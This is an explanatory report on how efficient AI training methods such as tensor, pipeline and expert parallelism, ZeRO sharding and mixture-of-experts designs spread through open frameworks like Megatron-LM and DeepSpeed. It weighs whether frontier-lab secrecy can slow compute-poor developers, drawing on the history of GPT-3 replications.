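# How chip vendors, cloud providers and open frameworks spread efficient AI training methods, and what lab secrecy can still slow

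## What makes training cheaper, and why secrecy might not slow its spread

An efficiency method is a technique that lowers the cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance. Some methods split a model across thousands of chips, some use less precise numbers in the arithmetic, and some change the model's design. Companies keep some of the methods they invent private, but many others come out as papers and free software, often from firms that sell or rent training chips and earn more when more people train models. Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI want the leading developers to keep their methods secret, so that fewer people can build such systems cheaply. Whether that would work depends on which methods the developers control and on what outsiders can do with the rest.

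### The cost of a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens, compare its predictions with the text that follows, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate of a run's compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in its first phase, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A later phase, in which the model learned by attempting tasks, ran on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks.

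These chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many multiplications at once. Nvidia's B300 has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reported 34 to 40% utilisation on B300s across five model sizes, in runs that spread the work more evenly over the chips than ordinary training does. At 40%, one B300 would need about a million hours for the first phase of Beam. Halving utilisation to 20% would double both the hours and the bill.

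Much of the difference comes from the framework, the reusable software that divides a training run among many chips and keeps them busy. Nvidia's framework is Megatron-LM, whose core library is Megatron Core. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, when training a model of the DeepSeek-V3 design, the framework reaches 368 trillion operations a second per chip on the older H100 and 1,233 trillion on the GB300.

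One identity ties these quantities together:

**effective compute = money × peak operations per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic multiplier**

The first three factors give the number of operations a developer actually performs. The algorithmic multiplier converts that number into the operations an older method would have needed for the same performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the underlying chain in two steps, from money to operations and from operations to performance. The identity splits the first step in two and simplifies the second to a single number.

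Suppose a developer has $10 million, and an hour on a B300 costs $4 (an invented round price). At peak speed, a dollar buys about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. With utilisation at 20% and a multiplier of 1, the full budget buys about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, a little more than the first phase of Beam required. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Factor affected | Effective compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
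|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4 |
| The budget doubles to $20 million | money, × 2 | 8 |
| Chips improve for a year | peak operations per dollar, × 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Better software raises utilisation to 40% | utilisation, × 2 | 8 |
| A better model design needs a third of the operations | algorithmic multiplier, × 3 | 12 |
| All four together | × 15.6 | 62 |

The factors of 1.3 and 3 are yearly rates that Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, takes from earlier estimates. Even without the larger budget, the other three changes multiply effective compute by 7.8. The developer can use the gain to train a stronger model for the same $10 million or to repeat the original run for about $1.3 million. Pilz and colleagues call these the performance effect and the access effect.

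### Systems methods and algorithmic methods

A systems method gets more useful operations out of each dollar of hardware, so it raises the product of the two middle factors. An algorithmic method gets more performance out of each operation, so it raises the multiplier. Buying a newer chip also raises operations per dollar, but anyone with the money can do that.

Many systems methods don't change the model's mathematics. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that nine of them had taken a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of the nine compute exactly the same result more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model, although testing them at scale required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides the data that training must hold in memory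 among many chips, is in this group.

Low-precision training is a systems method that does change the computed numbers. Chips built for the 8-bit FP8 and 4-bit NVFP4 formats calculate faster in them than in BF16, but less exactly. Where the gain appears in the identity depends partly on which peak speed is used to calculate utilisation. Tao and colleagues measured their 8-bit run against the chip's 16-bit peak, so part of the benefit of the shorter format appears in their figures as higher utilisation. It is therefore safer to compare the product of peak speed and utilisation than either factor alone.

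The two kinds of method also depend on each other, as the mixture of experts (MoE) shows. In this design a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The design is an algorithmic method: for the same performance, a good MoE model can need fewer operations than a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter. But tokens must travel to their experts and back, and the chips must store and update all the experts, including the idle ones. Tao and colleagues write the comparison as a product:

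GPU-hours for MoE ÷ GPU-hours for dense = (FLOP for MoE ÷ FLOP for dense) × (speed of dense ÷ speed of MoE)

Here speed means useful operations per GPU-hour. In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, the MoE model needs half the operations but saves only 7.5% of the time on poor infrastructure, compared with 40% on good infrastructure. Expert parallelism is one of the systems methods that recover the lost saving. It places different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

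The multiplier is by far the hardest factor to measure. The threefold yearly gain in the table comes from models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the long first phase. For models from 2023 to 2025, with later phases included, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of the gain to better training data, even though the gain is called "algorithmic".

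The multiplier also differs between developers. Epoch AI draws on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Both scales are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in modern runs is an extrapolation. If the trend holds, a small developer gains less from the same idea than a large one.

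### Who makes, spreads and uses the methods

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and keep many of their methods private. Chip vendors, above all Nvidia, design and sell the processors, and cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, rent them out. Open frameworks, such as Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, are free code that implements training methods. Developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Reflection and the non-profit institute Ai2, let anyone download the trained parameters, and several also publish their training methods. Tao and colleagues built their software at Ai2. A compute-poor actor is a developer with at most about a tenth of the leading labs' computing power, such as a university group, a start-up, or a government or criminal organisation with a modest cluster.

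### Why some people want efficiency methods kept secret

As training gets cheaper, more developers can build models with any given capability, including harmful ones. Pilz and colleagues expect capabilities such as designing biological weapons or exploiting software flaws to appear first in models from the developers who spend most, and to reach others as costs fall. Governments and companies can use the time in between to prepare defences, and they have more of it if secrecy keeps costs from falling for other developers.

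*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how more efficient training could undermine regulation. States might agree to ban training runs above some amount of compute and to monitor every large cluster of chips. But as efficiency improves, developers would eventually be able to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, and then on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer GPU would be enough, and controlling AI through compute would be nearly impossible.

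Others start from rivalry between states. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* warns that American investment in AI counts for little if China can steal the finished models or the key technical breakthroughs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy institute RAND, likewise notes that a country with stolen methods could offset a shortage of chips, though it takes no position on which methods labs ought to protect. Secrecy might hinder a well-funded state with good engineers without much hindering a small group with a few hundred GPUs, or the reverse. The question here is mainly about small groups.

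### The argument that secrecy cannot do much

The case against relying on secrecy runs as follows.

1. The efficiency methods that matter most are ones that the hardware and tooling ecosystem publishes.
2. Chip vendors and cloud providers profit from publishing them and will go on doing so.
3. Once someone has packaged a method, compute-poor actors can use it cheaply.
4. Governments cannot restrict publication at an acceptable cost.

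Therefore lab secrecy cannot slow the spread of capable AI by much.

Packaging, in the third premise, means turning a method into tested code, chip support and instructions, so that others can use it without rediscovering it. The conclusion needs all four premises. If the important methods were private, or if firms stopped publishing, lab secrecy would slow their spread considerably. If public methods were too hard to use, publication would help only developers who were already capable. And if governments could easily close the public channel, they could make secrecy effective.

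The first premise has a good deal of support. Barnett traced the main ingredients of two open models, both leading at the time, to published work. RAND's own examples of valuable insights include ZeRO, 8-bit training and mixture of experts, all of which are public. Both sets of examples are biased toward public methods, because Barnett left out closed models and RAND could not be expected to publish secrets. Ai2 offers firmer evidence. Its engineers built their system on Nvidia's libraries for communication and matrix arithmetic, with an optional component from DeepSeek, and ran a model of 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs.

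The second premise rests on the economics of complements, products that make another product more valuable. Free training software makes a GPU worth more to its buyer, so a vendor gains from giving away methods that a lab would prefer to keep secret. The third holds because copying a method is cheaper than inventing it, since users need only download the software and spend some engineering time, without funding the failed experiments. The fourth holds because universities, start-ups and frontier labs use the same code that would help a dangerous developer. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of restricting such research, but acknowledges that restrictions may be difficult to enforce and verify, and observes that frontier companies still publish work on training across scattered clusters.

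### The argument that the secret remainder decides

Proponents of the rival view accept most of these facts but deny that they settle the matter. They argue that all developers, including frontier labs, have the packaged methods, so those methods cannot explain why one developer gets more from a dollar than another. The explanation must be unpublished algorithmic ideas, better data, and the recipe, meaning the full set of choices and settings that makes a method work in a real training run. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found clear evidence of such developer-specific advantages in data on 809 models.

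The cost identity gives the view some support. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so a developer who already achieves 40% can gain at most another factor of 2.5 by raising it. The algorithmic multiplier has no such ceiling, and if it grows threefold a year, it exceeds that factor within a year. If vendors publish mostly systems methods while labs withhold mostly algorithmic ones, published methods will account for the smaller share of the gains over time, and the first premise is false. A defender of the premise can reply that the transformer and AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, are public algorithmic methods. But both are old, and how much secrecy slows the spread depends on whether the newest methods are private and how long they stay that way.

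Ai2's experience also supports this side of the argument. Its first attempts at MoE training, one of them on an earlier configuration of Megatron-LM, ran slowly enough to threaten much of the expected saving. Its engineers then wrote a new training system with custom low-level code. Many actors with little compute have no such team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that even a stolen training recipe is of little use without the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The same is true of a recipe posted publicly. They also point out that a good method, unlike a single stolen model, improves every later model its owner trains.

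*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier. It acknowledges that proprietary progress could slow this process substantially, but finds that they still catch up in the long run as long as progress shared across the field does not stop altogether. Advocates of secrecy can accept that result, because their claim is about who reaches a dangerous capability first and how long the others take. A delay of even a year or two could be enough to find and fix the software flaws that a later, cheaper model would exploit.

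## Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and the replication of GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release the software used to train it. That software's main job was to divide a model too big for any single chip across many chips. Over the next two years other developers built models of similar size, some using free code from Nvidia and Microsoft. Their experience is early evidence of how long a lab can delay others by withholding a systems method.

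### Why a large model does not fit on one chip

Training a model takes much more memory than storing it. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counted 16 bytes for each parameter under the standard method at the time. Chips did most of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format for speed, but kept a 32-bit copy of each parameter so that rounding did not wipe out small adjustments. They also stored the parameter's gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with the parameter. Adam, the procedure that turned gradients into adjustments, needed two more numbers for each parameter.

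| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Parameter, 32-bit copy | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

For GPT-3 this comes to 175 billion × 16 bytes, or 2.8 terabytes (TB). Nvidia's A100 chip has at most 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so at least 35 of them are needed to hold these numbers. The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results that a model produces as it processes text and reuses to compute the gradients. For GPT-2, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 text sequences. A framework can cut this to about 8 GB by saving only some activations and recomputing the rest, which adds about a third more computation.

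*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 on a single V100, the chip OpenAI used, would take about 288 years, even with unlimited memory.

### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. The chips then average their gradients so all the copies make the same adjustment. This requires few changes to a developer's code, but each chip needs enough memory for the whole model. On V100s with 32 GB, Rajbhandari and colleagues ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters. Batch size also limits the number of chips, since each needs at least one sequence from the batch, and chips with very small shares work inefficiently.

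Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, found a way to do this for the transformer with little communication. Part of each layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. Suppose two chips share this work, and each takes half of A's columns and the matching half of B's rows. Each can then carry out all three steps on its own half, and the chips only have to add their outputs at the end:

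GeLU(XA)B = GeLU(XA₁)B₁ + GeLU(XA₂)B₂

If the chips split A by rows instead, they would have to exchange and add their partial results before applying GeLU, because GeLU(a + b) does not equal GeLU(a) + GeLU(b). Attention, the other main part of a transformer layer, can be split in a similar way. The chips then add partial results twice per layer as the model processes text and twice more as it computes gradients. Shoeybi's team at Nvidia added this way of splitting layers to an existing transformer program with a few extra communication steps, and trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s. Each chip ran at 76% of the speed that one V100 had reached alone on a smaller model.

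Tensor parallelism needs very fast links because all the chips that share a layer must take part in every sum. Nvidia's servers have such links between their GPUs, but the connections between servers are slower. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, GPU utilisation fell below 5%.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a set of whole layers, like stations on an assembly line. Neighbouring chips exchange only the results at the boundary between them, so slower links suffice. But the later chips have nothing to do at the start of a batch, and the earlier ones have nothing to do when most of the work has moved down the line. To shorten the wait, the framework cuts the batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle time as a fraction of the useful computing time is

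(p − 1) ÷ m

With eight stages and eight microbatches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 7/8, so the chips sit idle for almost half of the total time. With 64 microbatches, the ratio falls to 7/64, or 11%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced it further by giving each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. With v groups per chip, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but the chips have to send v times as much data.

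Narayanan and colleagues then combined all three methods. Tensor parallelism divided the work among the eight GPUs in a server, pipeline parallelism connected servers, and data parallelism put further copies of the model on the remaining chips. Their largest test used 3,072 A100s for a model of a trillion parameters, with tensor groups of eight, pipelines of 64 stages, and six copies. The chips ran at 52% of peak speed, or about 39% without counting the recomputed activations. The lower figure is close to what Tao and colleagues later reported for their mixture-of-experts models. Some poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism halved the speed on the same hardware. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s.

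### How ZeRO divides the memory

Data parallelism is simple but wastes memory, and Microsoft's researchers set out to reduce that waste. If 1,024 chips each hold a full copy of the model, they store the same 16 bytes per parameter 1,024 times. ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, shards this data, or splits it across the chips so that each keeps only a slice. Rajbhandari and colleagues described three stages of sharding, each adding to the one before.

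1. The chips shard the optimizer values, which are the 32-bit parameters and the two running averages. Each chip updates its own slice of the parameters and sends the result to the others.
2. The chips also shard the gradients. A chip that updates only one slice needs the averaged gradients for that slice alone, and can delete the rest.
3. The chips also shard the 16-bit parameters. Just before the model reaches a layer, the chips that hold its parameters send them to all the others, which delete them after use.

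For N chips, and for GPT-3 on 1,024 chips, the memory works out as follows.

| What the chips shard | Bytes per parameter on each chip | GPT-3, per chip | Data sent, relative to ordinary data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2,800 GB | 1 |
| Optimizer values | 4 + 12/N | 702 GB | 1 |
| Optimizer values and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 352 GB | 1 |
| Optimizer values, gradients and parameters | 16/N | 2.7 GB | 1.5 |

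Sharding the optimizer values and gradients adds no communication because the chips send updated parameters instead of averaged gradients. Also sharding the parameters increases communication by 50%, since the chips must collect every layer's parameters twice, once to process the text and once to compute the gradients.

With ZeRO alone, each chip's share of GPT-3 therefore fits in 80 GB only if the parameters, gradients and optimizer values are all sharded. The 2.7 GB figure also excludes activations. Partial sharding is useful when combined with tensor and pipeline parallelism. If those two methods split GPT-3 into 64 parts and 1,024 chips hold 16 copies of each part, each chip stores about 44 GB. Sharding only the optimizer values among the copies lowers that to about 13 GB.

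Microsoft released ZeRO in DeepSpeed. Much of the method's appeal was convenience, since researchers could train models of up to 13 billion parameters without rewriting them for tensor or pipeline parallelism. It performed less well on very large clusters. Narayanan and colleagues compared ZeRO's full sharding with their own combination of parallelism methods on a model of GPT-3's size, keeping the batch size fixed as they added chips. On 384 A100s, the two ran at similar speeds. On 1,536, ZeRO would have needed 74 days to finish training and the combined method 23. The comparison somewhat favors Nvidia's method, because the team tested ZeRO without tensor parallelism, which might have improved ZeRO's performance.

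### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI disclosed most of GPT-3's design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, lists the number and size of the layers, the batch size, the learning rate and the mix of training data. It has only a few sentences on how the work was divided among GPUs. OpenAI split the model both within matrix multiplications and across layers, and trained it on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided. An expert would recognise tensor and pipeline parallelism in this description, but could not reconstruct the layout or the schedule from it.

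When the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, outsiders already had many of the methods needed to train a model of that size. Nvidia had published Megatron-LM in September 2019, and Microsoft had published its paper on ZeRO that October. Rajbhandari and colleagues had combined the two to run models of up to 170 billion parameters, though only to measure speed. Outsiders still lacked a tested way to combine the methods efficiently on thousands of chips. Narayanan and colleagues published one, with code, in April 2021.

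Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, examined nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and surveyed others up to September 2022. It found 13 "GPT-3-like" models, meaning dense language models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. The study's database of costs, team sizes and dates contains many estimates. Developers do not announce every model they train, so the study covers only publicly known models.

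DeepMind was the quickest to follow, finishing training of Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper by Cottier's count. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports performance comparable to GPT-3's. Meta also released its code and a logbook of problems during training. The table shows the frameworks behind six of the models that Cottier discusses.

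| Model | Developer | Made public | Training software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | August 2021 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | JAX, Haiku |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a volunteer collective | February 2022 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | JAX, T5X |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Megatron-LM |
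| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face | July 2022 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed |

Haiku and T5X build on JAX, Google's free library for numerical computing. The two labs that most clearly surpassed GPT-3 therefore did so without Nvidia's or Microsoft's frameworks, and DeepMind had finished Gopher before Narayanan's paper came out. The open frameworks mattered to the developers trailing those two labs, including one as large as Meta.

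Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle to building GPT-3-like models, followed by machine-learning and engineering skill. Cottier also ranked what sped developers up the most, with publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, followed by donated compute and then open training tools. For the average project, Cottier estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval from 3 to 81 times. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, independent group, very small company or state laboratory had produced a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

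Cottier also described a "diffusion cascade". When a lab keeps its model closed, others gradually fill in what it left out by publishing tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, so the next developer has less to work out alone. Cottier rated open-source tools the most important of these, at five out of five, ahead of details accumulated from different papers, at four. On this account, a lab that wants to slow the spread of a model has to worry about its training software and infrastructure, and about what others publish, as well as the model itself.

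### Less skill, but nearly as much compute

EleutherAI provides the best evidence that the frameworks lowered the skill barrier. It set out to replicate GPT-3 with volunteers, two of whom did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. Their code ran at 117 trillion operations a second on each A100, which was 87% of the 135 trillion that Narayanan and colleagues, specialists at Nvidia, had reported for a model of similar size.

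Sid Black, the project's main contributor, told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and slow to work with and extend, but that Megatron-LM was "really fast" and the team was glad to have both. A student who had earlier replicated GPT-2 said that a high-school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money. But GPT-2 had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and Black's experience suggests that the claim would have been too optimistic for GPT-3.

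EleutherAI never reached 175 billion parameters because it could not get enough GPUs, even with free access to some from the cloud company CoreWeave. Its GPT-NeoX-20B model used only about 30% of GPT-3's compute. Black thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3. Cottier suspected that this was too confident, since a full-size run would probably have brought new problems.

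Even models much smaller than GPT-3 took a lot of compute to train. *mGPT* (2022) describes a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens using both DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM. Training took about a tenth of GPT-3's compute but still occupied 512 V100s for 22 days.

Good software saves compute time, and tests by Narayanan and colleagues show that a bad layout can at least double the bill. But once a developer reaches ordinary utilisation, a better framework can save little more, and the cost of GPT-3-like models fell mainly for other reasons. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million and Meta's $1.7 million, and attributed most of the difference to newer chips. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. In 2022, DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models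 too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this made a further threefold saving possible. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters could have matched GPT-3 if trained on four times as many tokens.

Skill and compute are also partly interchangeable, because an inexperienced team wastes more runs. Cottier guessed that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million, but that four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have done it with $10 million. Open frameworks make the smaller budget go further, but they couldn't supply the millions of dollars that a university group lacked.

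Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its private code in advance, this would have sped up EleutherAI's model by about two months (range one to six months) and Meta's by about two weeks (range one to six weeks). These are guesses, but a larger effect on EleutherAI is plausible, because volunteers depend more on what others release, while a company with many engineers can write its own training software. Both figures are small compared with the 23 months that a replication took. They would presumably have been larger without Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, which had already replaced much of what OpenAI withheld.

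That supports the argument that secrecy can do little, at least for systems methods. It is much weaker evidence about algorithmic methods, because OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and settings, along with evidence that a much larger model would work well. Even the fastest rivals had needed to learn that building such a model was worth the money. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper or its earlier work on scaling, the next developer would have taken about six months longer to discover a comparable model, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

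### The open frameworks in 2025 and 2026

Megatron-LM has grown from a research demonstration into a product that about four Nvidia teams maintain. Bryan Catanzaro, the Nvidia vice president who named the project, described its history in January 2026 in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. Nvidia began it to show that its chips could train large transformers, and gave little thought to other users. After many complaints, the company put more engineering into the framework, especially Megatron Core. The teams have at times wanted to split the code into separate versions, and Nvidia has had to bring it back together.

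The interviewer, Nathan Lambert of Ai2, recalled that Megatron had a reputation for being very hard to use when he started working on language models. Three years later, founders of new language-model companies were telling him "Just use Megatron." This is one well-connected researcher's impression, not a count of users, but it fits the pace of development. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper from November, describes training trillion-parameter models at more than 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ operations a second). That is about 20 times the total speed that Narayanan and colleagues reached in 2021, though on much newer chips. The method's code is in Megatron Core. Nvidia also publishes settings tuned for speed on particular combinations of model and hardware, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 chips. A developer who downloads them no longer has to search for an efficient layout, but still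 needs the data, the chips and the rest of the training recipe.

Sharding has spread beyond DeepSpeed. PyTorch, the free library on which Megatron-LM runs, has its own version, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), which divides parameters, gradients and optimizer values much as ZeRO does. Megatron Core also has a version, which *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* used as the basis for its comparisons. In 2025 DeepSpeed moved from Microsoft to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit that also hosts PyTorch. Google continues to develop JAX and offers MaxText, a free JAX framework for training language models on Google's or Nvidia's chips. A small developer can now choose among several maintained versions of methods that existed only as research code when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

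These frameworks remain demanding to use and support. Catanzaro said that Megatron was still not nearly as easy to use as Hugging Face's libraries, and that much of Nvidia's software was so cumbersome that some people gave up before they got the speed their chips could deliver. Lambert said he was happy that Ai2's training code was not more popular, because its researchers could not support many more users.

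## Expert parallelism, a method carried by open software

The developers who copied GPT-3 mostly trained dense models. According to the cloud provider Nebius (2026), nearly all frontier models are now mixtures of experts, though some leading labs do not disclose their designs. Training such a model efficiently requires expert parallelism, which places the experts on different chips. Google described the method in 2020, and Microsoft, DeepSeek and Nvidia have since released code for it.

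### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each token draw on other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the single large feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts. It handles its tokens in four steps.

1. **Route.** A small network called the router gives each expert a score for each token, and picks the K experts with the highest scores.
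2. **Dispatch.** The framework sends the token to the chips that hold those K experts.
3. **Compute.** Each expert processes the tokens that reach it.
4. **Combine.** The experts' results travel back to the chip that the token came from, which adds them up in proportion to the scores.

If x is the list of numbers that represents a token, W the router's learned matrix and Eᵢ the i-th expert, then

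p(x) = softmax(Wx)

MoE(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), summed over the K experts with the highest pᵢ

Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive scores that add up to one. Suppose the router scores four experts at 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and K is 2. The output is 0.5 × E₁(x) + 0.3 × E₂(x), and the model does not run the other two experts on this token. Some models first rescale the two selected scores to add up to one, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375.

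DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts in each MoE layer and sends each token to eight of them. By Nvidia's count, the model has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. At six operations per parameter, that is about 220 billion operations per token, against 4.1 trillion for a dense model of the same total size. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives the actual figure as 250 billion, compared with 2.448 trillion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The two models also differ in their data and in many other ways, so the tenfold gap does not isolate the effect of the MoE design.

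### Why the experts go on different chips

An MoE model saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips must store and update every expert. At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 11 TB, which would fill 137 chips of 80 GB before counting any activations. A dense model of that size would need as many chips but about 18 times as much arithmetic per token. Chips training an MoE model therefore do less arithmetic relative to what they store, and they spend a larger share of their time exchanging data.

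Tensor parallelism, which cuts matrices into pieces, suits experts badly because their matrices are already small, and GPUs multiply small matrices inefficiently. Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole. If 64 chips share the 256 experts of a DeepSeek-V3 layer, each chip holds four, and each expert receives tokens from all 64 chips, so it has more to process at once. Even then, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, an expert typically processes about 128 tokens at a time, but a GPU needs thousands to reach its best speed.

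### The traffic between chips

The price of this arrangement is that every chip has to send different data to every other chip, a pattern known as all-to-all. For one dispatch, each chip sends about

T × K × h × (EP − 1) ÷ EP

values. T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the width of the model (how many numbers represent a token), and EP the number of chips that share the experts. The last fraction allows for the tokens whose experts happen to be on the same chip. With 4,096 tokens, eight experts each, a width of 7,168 and 64 chips, this gives

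4,096 × 8 × 7,168 × 63 ÷ 64 ≈ 231 million values

In BF16 each value takes two bytes, so the dispatch sends about 462 megabytes (MB), and the combine step sends about as much back. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, and computing the gradients repeats all the exchanges, so training on those 4,096 tokens generates about 107 GB of traffic.

The transfer time depends on the links between chips. Inside a server of eight H100s, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry about 450 GB a second from each chip, while the InfiniBand network between servers carries about 50. At those speeds, 462 MB would take one millisecond over NVLink and nine over InfiniBand.

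Nvidia's measurements are close to these estimates. The table gives the time in milliseconds for one dispatch, with the same width and number of tokens as in the example. It compares Nvidia's standard all-to-all routine with HybridEP, a program the company wrote specifically for expert parallelism.

| Chips sharing the experts | H100, standard | H100, HybridEP | GB200, standard | GB200, HybridEP |
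|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

On H100s, the standard routine slows more than fourfold when it goes from 8 chips to 16, because the second eight are in another server. The GB200 system hardly slows, because its NVLink connections join 72 chips. Nvidia's engineers found that when 64 chips share DeepSeek-V3's experts, unoptimised traffic between chips takes about 20% of training time on GB200s and 40 to 60% on H100s.

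Software can reduce the delay by sending less data. The standard routine sends a separate copy of a token to each of its eight experts, even when several of them are in the same server. HybridEP and DeepSeek's library, DeepEP, send only one copy over the network to each server that needs the token, then use NVLink to pass it on within the server. If the router chose experts at random, a token's eight experts would be spread over about five of the eight servers, so the network would carry about five copies instead of eight.

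A framework can also reduce the time chips spend waiting for data by working on two microbatches at once, so that the chips compute on one while they exchange data for the other. On H100s that already used DeepEP, Nvidia's engineers cut the time spent waiting for these exchanges from 30–40% of each training step to under 5%. However, the technique takes extra memory, and DeepEP occupied part of each chip's processing capacity, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient.

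Uneven routing causes a further delay. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts take longer to finish, and the other chips have to wait. Training can make the imbalance worse, because experts that receive few tokens learn little.

### From Google's paper to open code

*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) dealt with both problems at a scale nobody had reported before. The Google team spread the experts of a translation model over 2,048 of the company's own chips, called TPUs. To keep the load even, they limited how many tokens each expert could process and added a penalty for uneven routing to the training objective. If both of a token's experts were full, the token skipped the layer.

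The largest model had 600 billion parameters and trained in four days, using 22 years of TPU-core time. It translated better than Google's best dense model, which had 2.3 billion parameters and used 235 years of TPU-core time. The 600-billion-parameter model was 16 times as large as an MoE model with 37.5 billion parameters but took only 3.6 times as much compute to train.

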